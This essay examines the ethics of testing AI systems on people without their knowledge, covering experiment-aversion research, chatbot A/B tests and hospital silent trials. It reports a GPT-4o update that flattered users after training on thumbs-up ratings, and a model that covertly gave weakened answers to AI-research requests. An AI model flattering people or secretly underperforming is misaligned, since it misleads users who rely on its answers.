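Meyer defends secret tests only when they are low-risk, they study how a practice affects the people subject to it, and, as the Belmont commission also held, secrecy is necessary to the study. She favors ethics review beforehand and debriefing afterwards. The law professor Ryan Calo objected that companies sometimes experiment to get more money out of their customers, and asked how anyone could tell those tests from harmless ones without being notified. Meyer replied that her op-ed, written with Christopher Chabris, took no position on who should judge whether a test is low-risk. That is a fair defense of an 800-word article, but it doesn't answer Calo's question, and the vendor of the system that reads Ruth Adler's disability claim would surely describe its own test as low-risk.

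### Do people object to the test or to what is in it?

In the paper presented in the talk, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) ran 16 online studies with 5,873 participants to check whether people judge this way. In the first, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants to prevent deadly infections from tubes that doctors insert into large veins. One group read that he prints a list of safety precautions on the back of every doctor's badge. A second group read that he puts the list on a poster in every treatment room. A third read that he runs an experiment, randomly assigning patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. Participants rated the director's decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

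The badge scored 3.93 on average and the poster 4.35, but the experiment scored 2.74. The effect was about as strong among health care workers but smaller outside medicine. In the scenario closest to a trial of AI, the design of autonomous vehicles, the two policies scored 4.20 and 3.98 and the experiment 3.51. That is a clear gap, but 3.51 is above the neutral midpoint, so the average participant found the experiment acceptable. A scenario about basic income showed no significant gap.

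The researchers also read participants' explanations in four of the studies. Of those who had rated an experiment, 18 percent complained that its subjects had not consented or been told about it. Fewer than 1 percent of those who had rated a policy said the same, although the policies also affected people without their consent. Another 24 percent objected to "experimenting" or to treating people like guinea pigs. Some participants believed that experts already know what works, or ought to. Patrick Heck, one of the researchers, told Nautilus for *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* that people feel safer if they imagine that their hospital's director is omniscient. For the same reason, an agency that rolls out an AI system to every office may inspire more confidence than one that admits it needs a trial, even if the first agency has no evidence.

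Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argued in *Experimentation Aversion* that most of these results came from the way Meyer and colleagues compared averages. Suppose a restaurant can serve a dessert made with dairy or one made with peanuts. If 30 percent of the guests can't eat dairy and another 30 percent can't eat peanuts, 30 percent will object to each dessert. But if the restaurant assigns the desserts at random, 60 percent will object because they might get the one they can't eat, even though none of them objects to experiments in general.

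The remedy is to compare each person's rating of the experiment with that person's rating of the option they like less, which researchers call the worst arm. Suppose one person rates A at 5 and B at 1, and another rates A at 1 and B at 5. Both options average 3. If both people rate the experiment at 2, it looks less popular than either option, but each person prefers it to their worst arm, which they rated at 1.

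In the studies by Meyer and colleagues, each participant rated only one thing, so nobody's worst arm was known. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated it by pairing ratings of A with ratings of B. To make the pairs realistic, they asked 99 new people to rate both options and measured how strongly the two ratings correlated. Across the seven scenarios they reanalyzed, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the worst arms, so the aversion to experiments disappeared. Meyer and colleagues did not accept that their analysis was wrong. They described the reanalysis as combining new data with some of theirs to reach a different conclusion.

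Participants still showed an aversion to the experiment in the hospital scenario and in one about blood pressure drugs, which Dietvorst and colleagues attributed to the wording. Only participants who read about the experiment learned that the director had thought of two ways to save lives and was withholding one of them from each patient. Dietvorst and colleagues also pointed out that the best-known controversies involved options people would have rejected even without an experiment. It would have been unacceptable for OkCupid to lie to all its users about their match scores, so the first premise of Meyer's argument is false in that case.

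Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment, which showed each person's worst arm directly. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored below the worst arm. In the genetic testing scenario, the experiment averaged 3.17 and the worst arm 3.65. The exception was the autonomous vehicle scenario, where the experiment averaged 3.62 and the worst arm 3.31. This is good evidence that the dessert problem doesn't explain everything. People were also divided. Averaged across the scenarios, 44 percent ranked the experiment last and 37 percent ranked it first. About a quarter met the strictest standard for the illusion, calling the experiment inappropriate while objecting to neither policy.

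The effect also depends on how researchers ask. Mažar, Elbæk and Mitkidis (2023) argued against a general aversion in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, they ran seven studies with medical scenarios and found the effect only in the one that copied the original exactly. In the others, they changed the wording, offered more ways to respond and recruited people from several Western countries. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the team had changed too many things at once to learn which of them mattered. Participants had to judge several hospitals on six measures each and may have stopped paying attention, and some of the measures did show an aversion. Bas and colleagues are right that this is weak evidence against the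 original finding, but because the effect can disappear when the questions change, it is hard to use it to predict how claimants or patients would react to a particular trial.

All these studies asked what people think of somebody else's decision. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, let people make the decision themselves. A German program that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators could send a letter stressing what households lose by not taking part, put a reminder inside the refrigerator, or run an experiment that assigned the two at random. When the researchers asked which choice was morally most appropriate, 39 percent of participants picked the experiment. When they asked what participants would do if they were in charge, 61 percent picked it. When they told 500 people that their choice might determine what happened to 200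 real households, 72 percent chose the experiment. So did 67 percent of 75 policy-makers and practitioners.

People who disapprove of experiments in the abstract may therefore still want one when they have a decision to make and don't know the answer. But the participants were choosing for households that had no say under any of the options, and the worst likely outcome was that a household kept its old refrigerator. The results show that many people will put others in a harmless test, but they don't show that those people would be content to be in a hidden one themselves. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* (Briscese and List, 2026) describes another planned survey experiment, intended partly to find out whether policy-makers dislike evaluation itself or just distrust particular studies.

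### When B is an AI system

Whether it is wrong to object to a test depends on whether Meyer's premises hold for that test, so no survey can settle it. The premises hold quite well for some trials of AI. Suppose a state has openly used a recommender on disability claims for three years, with a good record, and the vendor's new version did equally well on several thousand old files. The state could install the new version everywhere, and few people would expect it to ask each claimant first. It would be strange to insist on consent only because the state instead uses the new version for a random half of claimants and checks the results.

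The first trial of a recommender, by contrast, compares a caseworker reading the file alone (A) with a caseworker advised by a system whose error rate on real claims nobody knows (B). As Dietvorst and colleagues note, the typical A/B test compares the status quo with something new, whereas the badge and the poster were both new.

These invented figures illustrate the state's choice. It decides 10,000 claims a year, and caseworkers working alone wrongly refuse 8 percent of them. Using the system might raise that to 10 percent or lower it to 6.

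| What the state does for a year | Wrongful refusals if the system makes caseworkers worse | Wrongful refusals if it makes them better |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the caseworkers alone | 800 | 800 |
| Gives the system to a random half | 900 | 700 |
| Gives the system to everyone | 1,000 | 600 |

If the system is harmful, the test does half the damage of a rollout, and at the end of the year the state has the evidence to stop. Anyone who would accept the rollout but rejects the test as too risky is making the mistake that Meyer describes. But someone who rejects both is consistent. They think no agency should use a system with unknown errors on every disabled claimant in the state, so they reject the premise that B is acceptable for everyone. The test may still be justified, since the right-hand column shows that relying on caseworkers alone could leave 200 people without their benefits. But the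 justification would then have to be that the knowledge is worth the risk. Doctors justify drug trials the same way, and those trials normally require consent.

Meyer accepts this. Besides testing in midstream and never testing, she describes a third option for innovations likely enough to do serious harm: trying them on small groups before anyone may roll them out, as with new medicines. She adds that people in such trials almost always give informed consent, because researchers can't monitor them closely without their knowledge. Her argument for secret tests applies to practices an organization is already entitled to impose on people, and an untested recommender for disability claims shouldn't be one of them.

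Defenders of the test might answer that nobody has properly tested the caseworkers either. Meyer and colleagues observe that ordinary life is often "the A condition of an A/B test" that nobody ran, and an established process can be a bad one. But more is known about caseworkers' errors than about the software's. Years of appeals show the state where caseworkers go wrong, and claimants' lawyers know what to look for. Caseworkers also make different mistakes from one another, so a second reader often catches them, whereas a software fault can recur in every file of the same kind.

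Medical researchers have a stricter standard for not knowing which treatment is better, called equipoise. *Is equipoise a useful concept to justify randomised controlled trials* explains it as collective uncertainty among clinicians, which can justify a randomized trial even if individual doctors have a preference. A vendor that has never run its system on old files is also uncertain, but only because it hasn't checked. The state should not be able to satisfy Meyer's second premise by skipping easy tests that would have shown which option is worse.

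Even good average results may not be enough. According to *Beyond ATE* (2025), a paper on the design of A/B tests, a positive average can hide groups of people whom the new version harms. A recommender might do well on short typed files and badly on long ones like Adler's. For claimants like her, B would be the worse option throughout the trial, and the analysts would discover this only if they examined long files separately.

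The second premise also requires that people have no preference between A and B, but many do when AI is involved. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports that people are often less satisfied with a decision when they learn an algorithm made it, partly because they think algorithms ignore individual circumstances. Some of this aversion is unreasonable, since people may reject an algorithm even when it leads to better outcomes. But Meyer and colleagues allow that a patient may decline a trial because she prefers one treatment's side effects to the other's. A claimant who wants a person to judge her case without a machine's advice has the same kind of preference. She would object to a rollout just as much, so her objection isn't an aversion to experiments.

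### Who can see a rollout?

A test can also be harder to discover and challenge than a rollout. A state that gives a recommender to every office has to pay for it, train the staff and usually announce it. If the system starts refusing people with spinal injuries, lawyers across the state will notice the pattern, and disability organizations can go to the legislature. In a hidden A/B test, Adler's lawyer might find a nearly identical claim that succeeded and blame inconsistency between caseworkers, when the difference actually came from a random assignment recorded on the vendor's server.

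Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024), in *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, consider this lack of awareness central to the anger at platform experiments. One of their examples is a LinkedIn test that varied the mix of close and distant contacts suggested to users. The test may have affected some people's job prospects in ways that nobody will ever fully know.

In the scenarios about badges and posters, Meyer and colleagues never mentioned whether the director would ask for consent, so they treated the versions as equal in that respect. But every patient can see a poster on the wall, while a patient can't see that a director assigned her to that room at random. Some of the 18 percent who complained about missing consent or notice may have been reacting to that difference. The researchers counted the two complaints together, so their figures don't show how many participants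 would have been satisfied with notice.

AI rollouts are not always visible either, since a vendor can update its software remotely for every office at once. A secret rollout of a bad version is worse than a secret test because it affects everyone and leaves no comparison group that could reveal the damage. A test can also make a system easier to challenge. If the state publishes the results, Adler's lawyer can cite the error rate for long files, which the state might never have measured in a rollout. Meyer thinks organizations sometimes have a duty to publish, particularly if they tested people without consent, found something important and decided not to change what they do.

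Secrecy is therefore a separate wrong from randomization, and Meyer's argument doesn't excuse it. She shows that if a state may impose either of two procedures without consent, it may also choose between them by coin toss without consent. But governments that change a benefit procedure without asking each claimant still publish the change. Being allowed to act without people's permission doesn't give a government the right to hide what it does from them. Meyer would answer that advance notice ruins some tests, such as the one on the savings letters, and that in those cases debriefing people afterward has to be enough. For other tests, a Rethinking Clinical Trials summary of one of her talks offers a simple way to avoid the backlash, which is to tell patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and ask whether they would be willing to help find out.

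## How do AI companies test new models on their users, and what do they say?

Chatbot companies could ask for consent more easily than hospitals can, because every user is already looking at a screen where the question could appear. They recruit volunteers to try some early features, but they also test new models and settings on people who never volunteered. Those people may find out only if the company announces the result or somebody notices a change.

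### How a chatbot A/B test works

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after a bad release, describes OpenAI's testing in detail. Engineers try many small adjustments to a trained model separately, then combine the promising ones into a single candidate. The candidate answers stored sets of test questions, experienced staff talk to it, and safety testers check how it responds to malicious users and to questions about subjects such as suicide. If OpenAI then believes the candidate is probably an improvement, the company runs an A/B test on a small number of users.

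In a typical test, software picks accounts at random for a test group. People in that group open the same app as everyone else, and the model may have the same name, but their messages go to the candidate model. OpenAI compares the groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use. People asked to choose between two answers can guess that a test is going on, but those who just get the candidate's answers have no such clue. If the results look good, managers can release the candidate to everybody.

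OpenAI calls its test groups small without giving their size, but even a small share of its users can be a lot of people. The company reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If, hypothetically, it gave a candidate model to 1 percent of them, the test would include 12 million people. If the model gave dangerously bad advice to one in 100,000 of those people, it would affect 120 users, too few to noticeably change the average rating from 12 million.

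### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tended to say what pleased people even when that was bad for them. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, though their main concern was its tone and style. No check at that stage measured sycophancy. The model had done well on the stored test questions, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the model. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that this was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version,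 which took about a day.

The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this update because it relied partly on the same kind of rating used to train the model. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the flattery, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Users' approval in the A/B test was therefore very weak evidence that the model's advice was good.

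The employees who sensed a problem knew they were examining a new model. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention telling the people in the A/B test, and someone whose chatbot warmly supports their plan to quit their job has little reason to suspect an experiment. The company's public explanation on May 2 was a debriefing of sorts, but users couldn't learn from it whether they had been in the test group.

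### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI promised to announce its updates to ChatGPT's models, even subtle ones, and to explain each update's known limitations. It also promised to add an "alpha" phase in some cases, in which users who opted in could try a model before launch.

OpenAI has mostly kept its promise to announce updates, judging by its *Model Release Notes* (2026), which run to August of that year. The entries since the sycophancy affair are more informative than some earlier ones. In August 2024, OpenAI announced a version that users tended to prefer in experiments, but admitted that it could not say exactly how the answers differed. It later described the sycophantic update as "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes." After the affair, it listed even a small change to the instructions for when GPT-4o should make an image.

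There were lapses. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model after its monitoring tools detected a rise in content flags. The version had been in use for less than a week and appears in the notes only because OpenAI withdrew it. On January 10, 2026, the company reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning before it answers, because users seemed to prefer faster replies. By mistake, it also reduced the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more careful work. The notes cover this in an entry dated February 4, when OpenAI restored the setting after more than three weeks. In that entry, OpenAI attributes its periodic changes to "ongoing experiments" but doesn't describe any.

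The promise about limitations was kept less well. A voice update in June 2025 came with a warning about lower audio quality and stray sounds that resembled ads. But the entries for small updates in February, March and May 2026 describe how the answers improved and list no known weaknesses.

The notes mention no alpha phase. OpenAI may still have run one, since a test with volunteers might not appear in a list of releases, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) cover alpha and beta services. The promise was also limited to "some cases." Still, the notes give no sign that opting in has become a regular step before an update. OpenAI never promised to stop running A/B tests on people who hadn't volunteered, or to announce those tests. Users who read every release note can learn which candidates OpenAI released, but not which ones it tested on them and dropped.

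### Do the tests favor models that keep people coming back?

Some critics think the GPT-4o affair points to a more general problem with A/B tests. When a company releases an update only if it beats the old version, the measure it uses determines which kinds of models it selects. The company can easily tell from its server data whether a person came back the next day, but it has a hard time telling whether an answer was true or good for that person. Return visits are also more closely tied to what the company earns. Over many rounds, the changes the company keeps will be the ones that bring people back, even if no engineer intended this.

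A model can bring people back by being useful, but also by flattering them, hiding its uncertainty so that they don't try a competitor, encouraging them to treat it as a friend, or ending each answer with a hint of another. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut down on what it called teaser-style phrasing, such as "You'll never believe…" It didn't explain where the phrasing came from. The episode gives the critics some support, because the model had learned a way to hold users' attention, but OpenAI also acted to reduce it.

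Selection through A/B tests is weak compared with training. Each test leads to one yes-or-no decision about a whole update, whereas training can adjust a model in response to enormous numbers of individually graded answers. A/B tests alone have probably not shaped chatbots much. The danger is greater when companies also train on users' reactions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or when they test far more often. OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, in September 2025.

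This is one reason users might want to know both that a test exists and what it measures. Many people would happily help a company find out which model explains tax forms better, but fewer would help it find out which one is harder to stop using.

### Shorter plans and a higher price in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can draft a plan for the user to approve before it changes any code. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic ran an A/B test in which a few thousand users got plans capped at 40 lines. After one of them complained publicly, the engineer explained the test and ended it.

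The cap matters because a programmer can catch a bad idea in the plan before it reaches the code. A shorter plan is quicker to read but may leave out an important step. Users who don't know about a test can also waste time looking for their own mistakes. Kris Kang, a product head at the software company JetBrains, told LeadDev (*How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis*, 2026) that after an unexplained change developers can't tell whether to blame their code, their prompt, the model or the other tools. The user who complained got an answer, but others in the test group may have spent the same week rewriting their prompts.

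In April, Anthropic tested whether new customers would accept a higher price for Claude Code, which came with the $20-a-month Pro plan. *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* (Willison, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its public pricing page without an announcement, so that the tool appeared only in plans costing $100 or $200. Programmers protested on social media. Anthropic's head of growth, Amol Avasare, replied on Twitter that this was a test on about 2 percent of new sign-ups and didn't affect existing subscribers. Willison doubted the figure at first, because everyone he had talked to saw the new prices. Avasare then said that changing the public page had been a mistake. Anthropic restored the page within hours, but the test apparently continued.

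A price test like this measures what people will pay rather than how well an AI system works, so it isn't a live trial of the system. But it shows how a company can reduce the anger without telling the people in the test anything. Restoring the page reassured the 98 percent who weren't in the test. The new customers in the other 2 percent could now see a public page offering Claude Code for $20 while their own sign-up excluded it, with no explanation unless they had read Avasare's posts. Willison objected mainly to the uncertainty. He had spent an hour trying to work out what had happened, and he teaches courses on a tool that his students might suddenly be unable to afford.

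The test of shorter plans took place in the month Claude Code began to get worse for other reasons. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes, none of them an A/B test. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it introduced a bug that made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning. On April 16, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between steps. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like the usual ones. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find it. When a company runs many overlapping tests, it can become unsure which version of the product its users have.

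Anthropic had at least explained the reduced reasoning in a message inside the product and shown people how to raise the level again, but most users kept the new default, and the company eventually reversed it. An opt-out that depends on busy people changing a setting protects only a minority of them. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that executives had also pointed to a public list of changes, but users who had complained for weeks said they felt "gaslit." Anthropic promised to explain its decisions more fully and, for any change that might make the model less intelligent, to test longer and roll it out gradually, which is itself a live trial.

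### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic faced a similar complaint in June 2026, though not about a test. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the new model gave deliberately weakened answers when it detected requests related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. These answers looked ordinary to users, whereas under Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity and biology, users saw a notice that a less powerful model was taking over.

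Anthropic meant the limits as a safeguard, not as a way to learn from these users, and defended them as a way to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. One reason to hide such a safeguard is that a determined rule-breaker who sees a refusal knows to rephrase the request. But the detector was bound to make mistakes, and a researcher with an innocent request would have relied on a bad answer without knowing it. For that researcher, it would have been much like getting the worse version in a secret A/B test, except that a test normally ends.

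Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. It had disclosed them in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document where a developer reports its safety testing. Specialists found the paragraph within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "appalling," and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage." The public notice let experts object on everyone's behalf, but users couldn't learn from it which of their answers Anthropic had weakened.

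About a day after the release, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff." It kept the limits but said it would make them visible. The critics were divided on whether a company should restrict AI research in this way, but Anthropic found the secrecy easiest to give up.

### What the terms allow

Users can learn almost nothing about this from the documents they accept. The passages that could allow live trials are general statements about changing and improving the service. The table draws on OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and *US privacy policy* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). For changes to Google's services, it uses Google's older general terms (2020), which are no longer current.

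| Company | Changes to the service | Use of conversations | What users can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May update it from time to time; 30 days' notice of price increases and of harmful changes to the terms themselves | Improving and developing services, and research | Use of their content to train models |
| Anthropic | May modify it at any time "without notice to you"; tries to give notice before ending a service | Improving services, developing products and training models | Training, except on conversations they rate or that Anthropic flags for safety review |
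| Google | In 2020, promised reasonable notice of harmful material changes, except in urgent cases | Improving and developing services, and measuring performance | Training on future chats, unless they send feedback |

Google comes closest to describing a live trial. One reason it gives under European law for processing Gemini conversations is to learn how to route requests to the new models best suited to answer them. A careful reader could infer that Google may send a question to a new model partly to see how well the model answers it.

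The opt-outs in the last column apply only to training. If someone turns training off, the company won't use their conversations to build the next model, but it can still have that model answer their questions. Facebook's policy had the same gap in 2014.

The companies also use the word "research" selectively. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) explains what the company collects from people who choose to take part in its research, such as studies, surveys and interviews. People who answer a survey about Claude therefore get a choice and a description of the data involved. Users get neither when their programming plans are suddenly cut to 40 lines, because that counts only as a change to the service. American research rules make much the same distinction between a professor's study and a vendor's product test.

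OpenAI does give notice when it removes a model. In May 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT after 30 days and o3 after 90. People who rely on a model need time to adjust to its removal, and they also need time when a company replaces the model under the same name for a test.

### Tests that people join knowingly

Companies already run trials that users knowingly join. Google (2026) offers early AI features in Gmail and Docs to people who opt in to its Workspace Experiments. It also puts unfinished features in a clearly labeled section of the Gemini website, according to Android Authority's *Gemini Labs arrives, giving a clear home for experimental features* (2026). Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?* reports that Google takes applications from people who want to test unreleased Gemini features.

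A company can also be open about a staged rollout. In October, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Terra was gradually reaching paying users, who could select it by name from a list. Early users may still run into its faults, but they know they are using a new model and can go back to another.

Public comparison sites such as LMArena exist to test models. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Developers enter unreleased models under code names, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in the spring of 2024. Hiding the names keeps people from voting for a favorite company. Visitors know they are taking part in a blind test and have agreed to it.

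Volunteers can't entirely replace A/B tests. Google wants "power users" who enjoy new technology for its tester program, and visitors to comparison sites may ask riddles they would never ask in ordinary use. Neither group can show how a model affects a lonely teenager who talks to it every night. Votes on comparison sites can also reward charm, as thumbs-up ratings did for GPT-4o. Companies therefore have a good reason to study ordinary users, but that alone doesn't justify doing so without telling them.

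### When the model under another company's service changes

Many people use these models without opening a chatbot. A business can send its customers' questions or files to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google through an API, a connection between computer programs, and present the answers as part of its own service. Some of OpenAI's updates apply to both ChatGPT and the API, including the changes to GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. AI companies typically let a business choose between a label that always points to the newest version and a dated version that stays the same, so a business that chooses the first accepts changes it can't foresee.

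Suppose the recommender that reads Ruth Adler's disability claim runs on such a model, and the vendor switches to a newer one. The error rate the vendor showed the state was measured on the old model, so it is no longer good evidence. Even if the new model makes as many mistakes, it may make them on different claims. Caseworkers who have learned to double-check the recommender's reading of handwritten notes might now be checking the wrong thing.

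Rajesh Jethwa, the chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that changes in a model's behavior affect the systems and delivery commitments that businesses build on it. He thinks a provider should explain what changed, when, who was affected and how it will prevent a recurrence. A business that expects this from its AI provider should do at least as much for its own clients. A travel agency whose chatbot recommends hotels could reasonably just mention the change in a list of updates. The vendor of the disability system should tell the state before switching models, test the new model on files like the state's, and let the agency keep the old version until it has seen the results. If the vendor skips those tests and watches what happens to real claims, it has begun a new live trial.

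Contracts tend to pass the duty along without ensuring that anyone tells the person affected. Under OpenAI's service terms, organizations with ChatGPT Enterprise accounts must get any necessary consents from their end users. If the state used such an account, the end users would be the caseworkers. OpenAI's privacy policy for consumers doesn't cover content that the company processes for business customers, so Adler couldn't rely on it either. The agency is the only party in the chain that has her address. At a minimum, it should record in her file which version of the model produced the recommendation, so that her lawyer can find out whether the refusal came just after a switch to a new version.

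## Does anyone need to know if the AI's output is never used?

The vendor of the system that reads Ruth Adler's disability claim could try a new model on her file and hide the result from her caseworker. The trial wouldn't affect the decision on her claim, so there may seem to be no reason to tell her about it. Hospitals also have to decide whether to tell patients when they run a silent trial, the medical name for a shadow deployment, and several have published how they decided.

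### How a silent trial works

A swollen kidney in a baby often gets better by itself, but some babies need surgery. Doctors may repeat ultrasound scans for years and carry out painful tests to find out which ones. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how a children's hospital in Toronto tested a model meant to predict the need for surgery from the ultrasound images.

From August to December 2020, the doctors examined and treated babies as usual. A separate team ran the images from each visit through the model and recorded its predictions where the doctors couldn't see them. The team later looked up which babies had had surgery and compared the predictions with those outcomes.

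On old records the model had scored 0.90 on a standard measure, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen blocked kidney above a randomly chosen healthy one. In the silent trial it scored 0.50, no better than guessing. At the cutoff the researchers had chosen, it marked every kidney as blocked. The babies in the trial were younger than those in the old records, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main problem was that the old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to 0.84, and in a second silent trial it reached 0.92.

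The earlier test could not have caught this, because its images were a random fifth of the same old records and came in the same format. Not every model fails this way. A German team reports in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* that its models' average score fell only from 94.8 to 94.2 percent when they moved from old records to live ones. But a hospital can't know beforehand whether the model it has bought will fail.

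Hiding the predictions also stops them from changing the outcomes used to judge the model. If the surgeons had seen them, they might have operated on some babies because the model suggested it, and the model would then have looked right. On a ward, visible predictions can instead make a model look wrong. If a nurse sees an alarm and treats the patient in time, the record shows a false alarm.

### What hospitals do about consent

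There is no agreed way to run silent trials, though an international group called CANAIRI is trying to write guidance for them. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduced the group in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*. They argued that hospitals use silent trials too little, and could also use them to check whether a system is fair to local patients and to involve those patients in the work. In 2026, researchers connected with the project published a review of silent trials in *Nature Health*. They found huge variation in methods and measures, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some teams reported statistics of no use to a doctor, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a separate review, notes that even the names for such trials vary.

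Hospitals also classify silent trials differently. The Toronto hospital approved the kidney study as research on human participants but did not require written consent from the babies' guardians. When British hospitals tried an AI system on chest X-rays, their governance teams approved it as a service evaluation, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. UW Health in Wisconsin silently tested software that looks for signs of opioid misuse in patients' notes. *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* describes the study as part of a quality improvement project, which the ethics board found exempt. The German team worked with anonymized data and did not consult an ethics committee. American researchers can typically expect a fast-track ethics review, according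 to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, but the board must also decide whether the software counts as a medical device.

None of these hospitals asked each patient for permission, and the argument for not asking is good. If the output can't reach anyone who treats the patient, it can't harm the patient's treatment. Asking would also make the results less reliable, because a model that works for volunteers may fail for everyone else.

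The usual waiver also requires that asking for consent be impracticable, and hospitals can be too lenient in judging this. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned six-month silent trial in the Toronto hospital's 42-bed intensive care unit, which admits about 200 children a month. The ethics board waived consent because the trial would not change anyone's care and the unit lacked the research staff to ask every family. The staff shortage is a fair reason not to ask each family for consent, but it doesn't explain why a hospital couldn't put up a poster. The medical trainees who would help to check the model were to hear about it at a meeting, ask questions and decide whether to volunteer. According to the paper's ethics statement, no patients were included, although the model was to process the heart rate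 and breathing data of as many as 1,200 patients.

Kwong and colleagues gave families a questionnaire about AI after their visits, so a hospital can also give families a paragraph about the model it is testing. Of the 44 who answered, 68 percent supported the use of AI in their care. Those who didn't were worried that it would come between them and their doctor, or felt they knew too little about it.

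A hospital can also let people refuse in advance. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* reports that the University of Minnesota's ethics board waived consent for a study of a commercial model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, but the researchers excluded everyone who had opted out of research when they first registered for care. This is a small burden for a hospital. Melissa McCradden, who leads CANAIRI and worked on both Toronto trials, wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. If that happens, a patient could be in several at once, and a letter about each would be excessive. A standing public notice that lists the current trials, with a single opt-out from research, would serve patients better.

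### When staff might see the output

All of this depends on the output staying hidden, which can be hard to ensure. In the intensive care trial, Tonekaboni and colleagues wanted clinicians' opinions of the predictions, because medical records don't show how much danger a child was in at a given minute. A trainee was to go to the bedside, scan a code and enter an estimate of the child's risk. Only then would the trainee see the model's curve and correct it. The trainees would have no direct responsibility for patients while taking part, to keep the predictions from affecting the children's care.

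This barrier is sensible but weak. A trainee who stands beside a child, sees the curve climbing and agrees with it can't decently say nothing. Speaking up may save the child, but it may also lead to treatment the child doesn't need, a risk the ethics board thought it had ruled out. A trial like this needs a written rule about when trainees must speak up, and a record of each time they do. If predictions regularly reach the people treating patients, the trial is no longer silent, and Mass General's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* treats disclosure as the minimum for any AI trial that may affect clinical decisions.

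### The patients only the system noticed

A harder objection applies when staff never see the system's output. In an invented example, a hospital runs a year-long silent trial of software that predicts which patients will suddenly get worse. That year 200 patients deteriorate, and staff notice 140 of them in time and miss 60. When analysts later open the stored predictions, they find that the system had flagged 30 of those 60.

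The hospital didn't show staff the AI's warnings about 30 patients, but doing so would not necessarily have helped all of them. If a third of the warnings came too late to help, and staff would have acted on only half of the rest, then showing them the warnings would have helped ten patients.

False alarms matter even more. Suppose the system raised 300 alarms about patients whom staff were not already worried about, and 30 were right. Most nurses would gladly check ten patients to find one in danger. If it raised 3,000 alarms to find the same 30 patients, staff would get about eight a day, 99 in 100 of them wrong, and after a month they would stop hurrying. Checking the alarms would also take time from other patients. If the distraction made staff miss 31 of the 140 patients they now catch, the hospital would do worse even if it saved all 30. During the trial, nobody knows which of these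 systems the hospital has, and nobody could pick out the 30 correct alarms from the rest.

So the hospital did not wrong these patients by keeping the system silent, provided that it was uncertain whether the system worked and was trying to find out. They received the same care they would have received without the trial. But the hospital owes them an honest account afterwards. If a family asks whether anything could have shown that their father was getting worse, the hospital should tell them about the stored alarm and how often such alarms were wrong. It owes the same honesty to the 30 patients whom both the staff and the system missed. The trial has also identified 60 people whose deterioration nobody noticed in time, and the hospital has reason to review their cases largely apart from any interest in the software.

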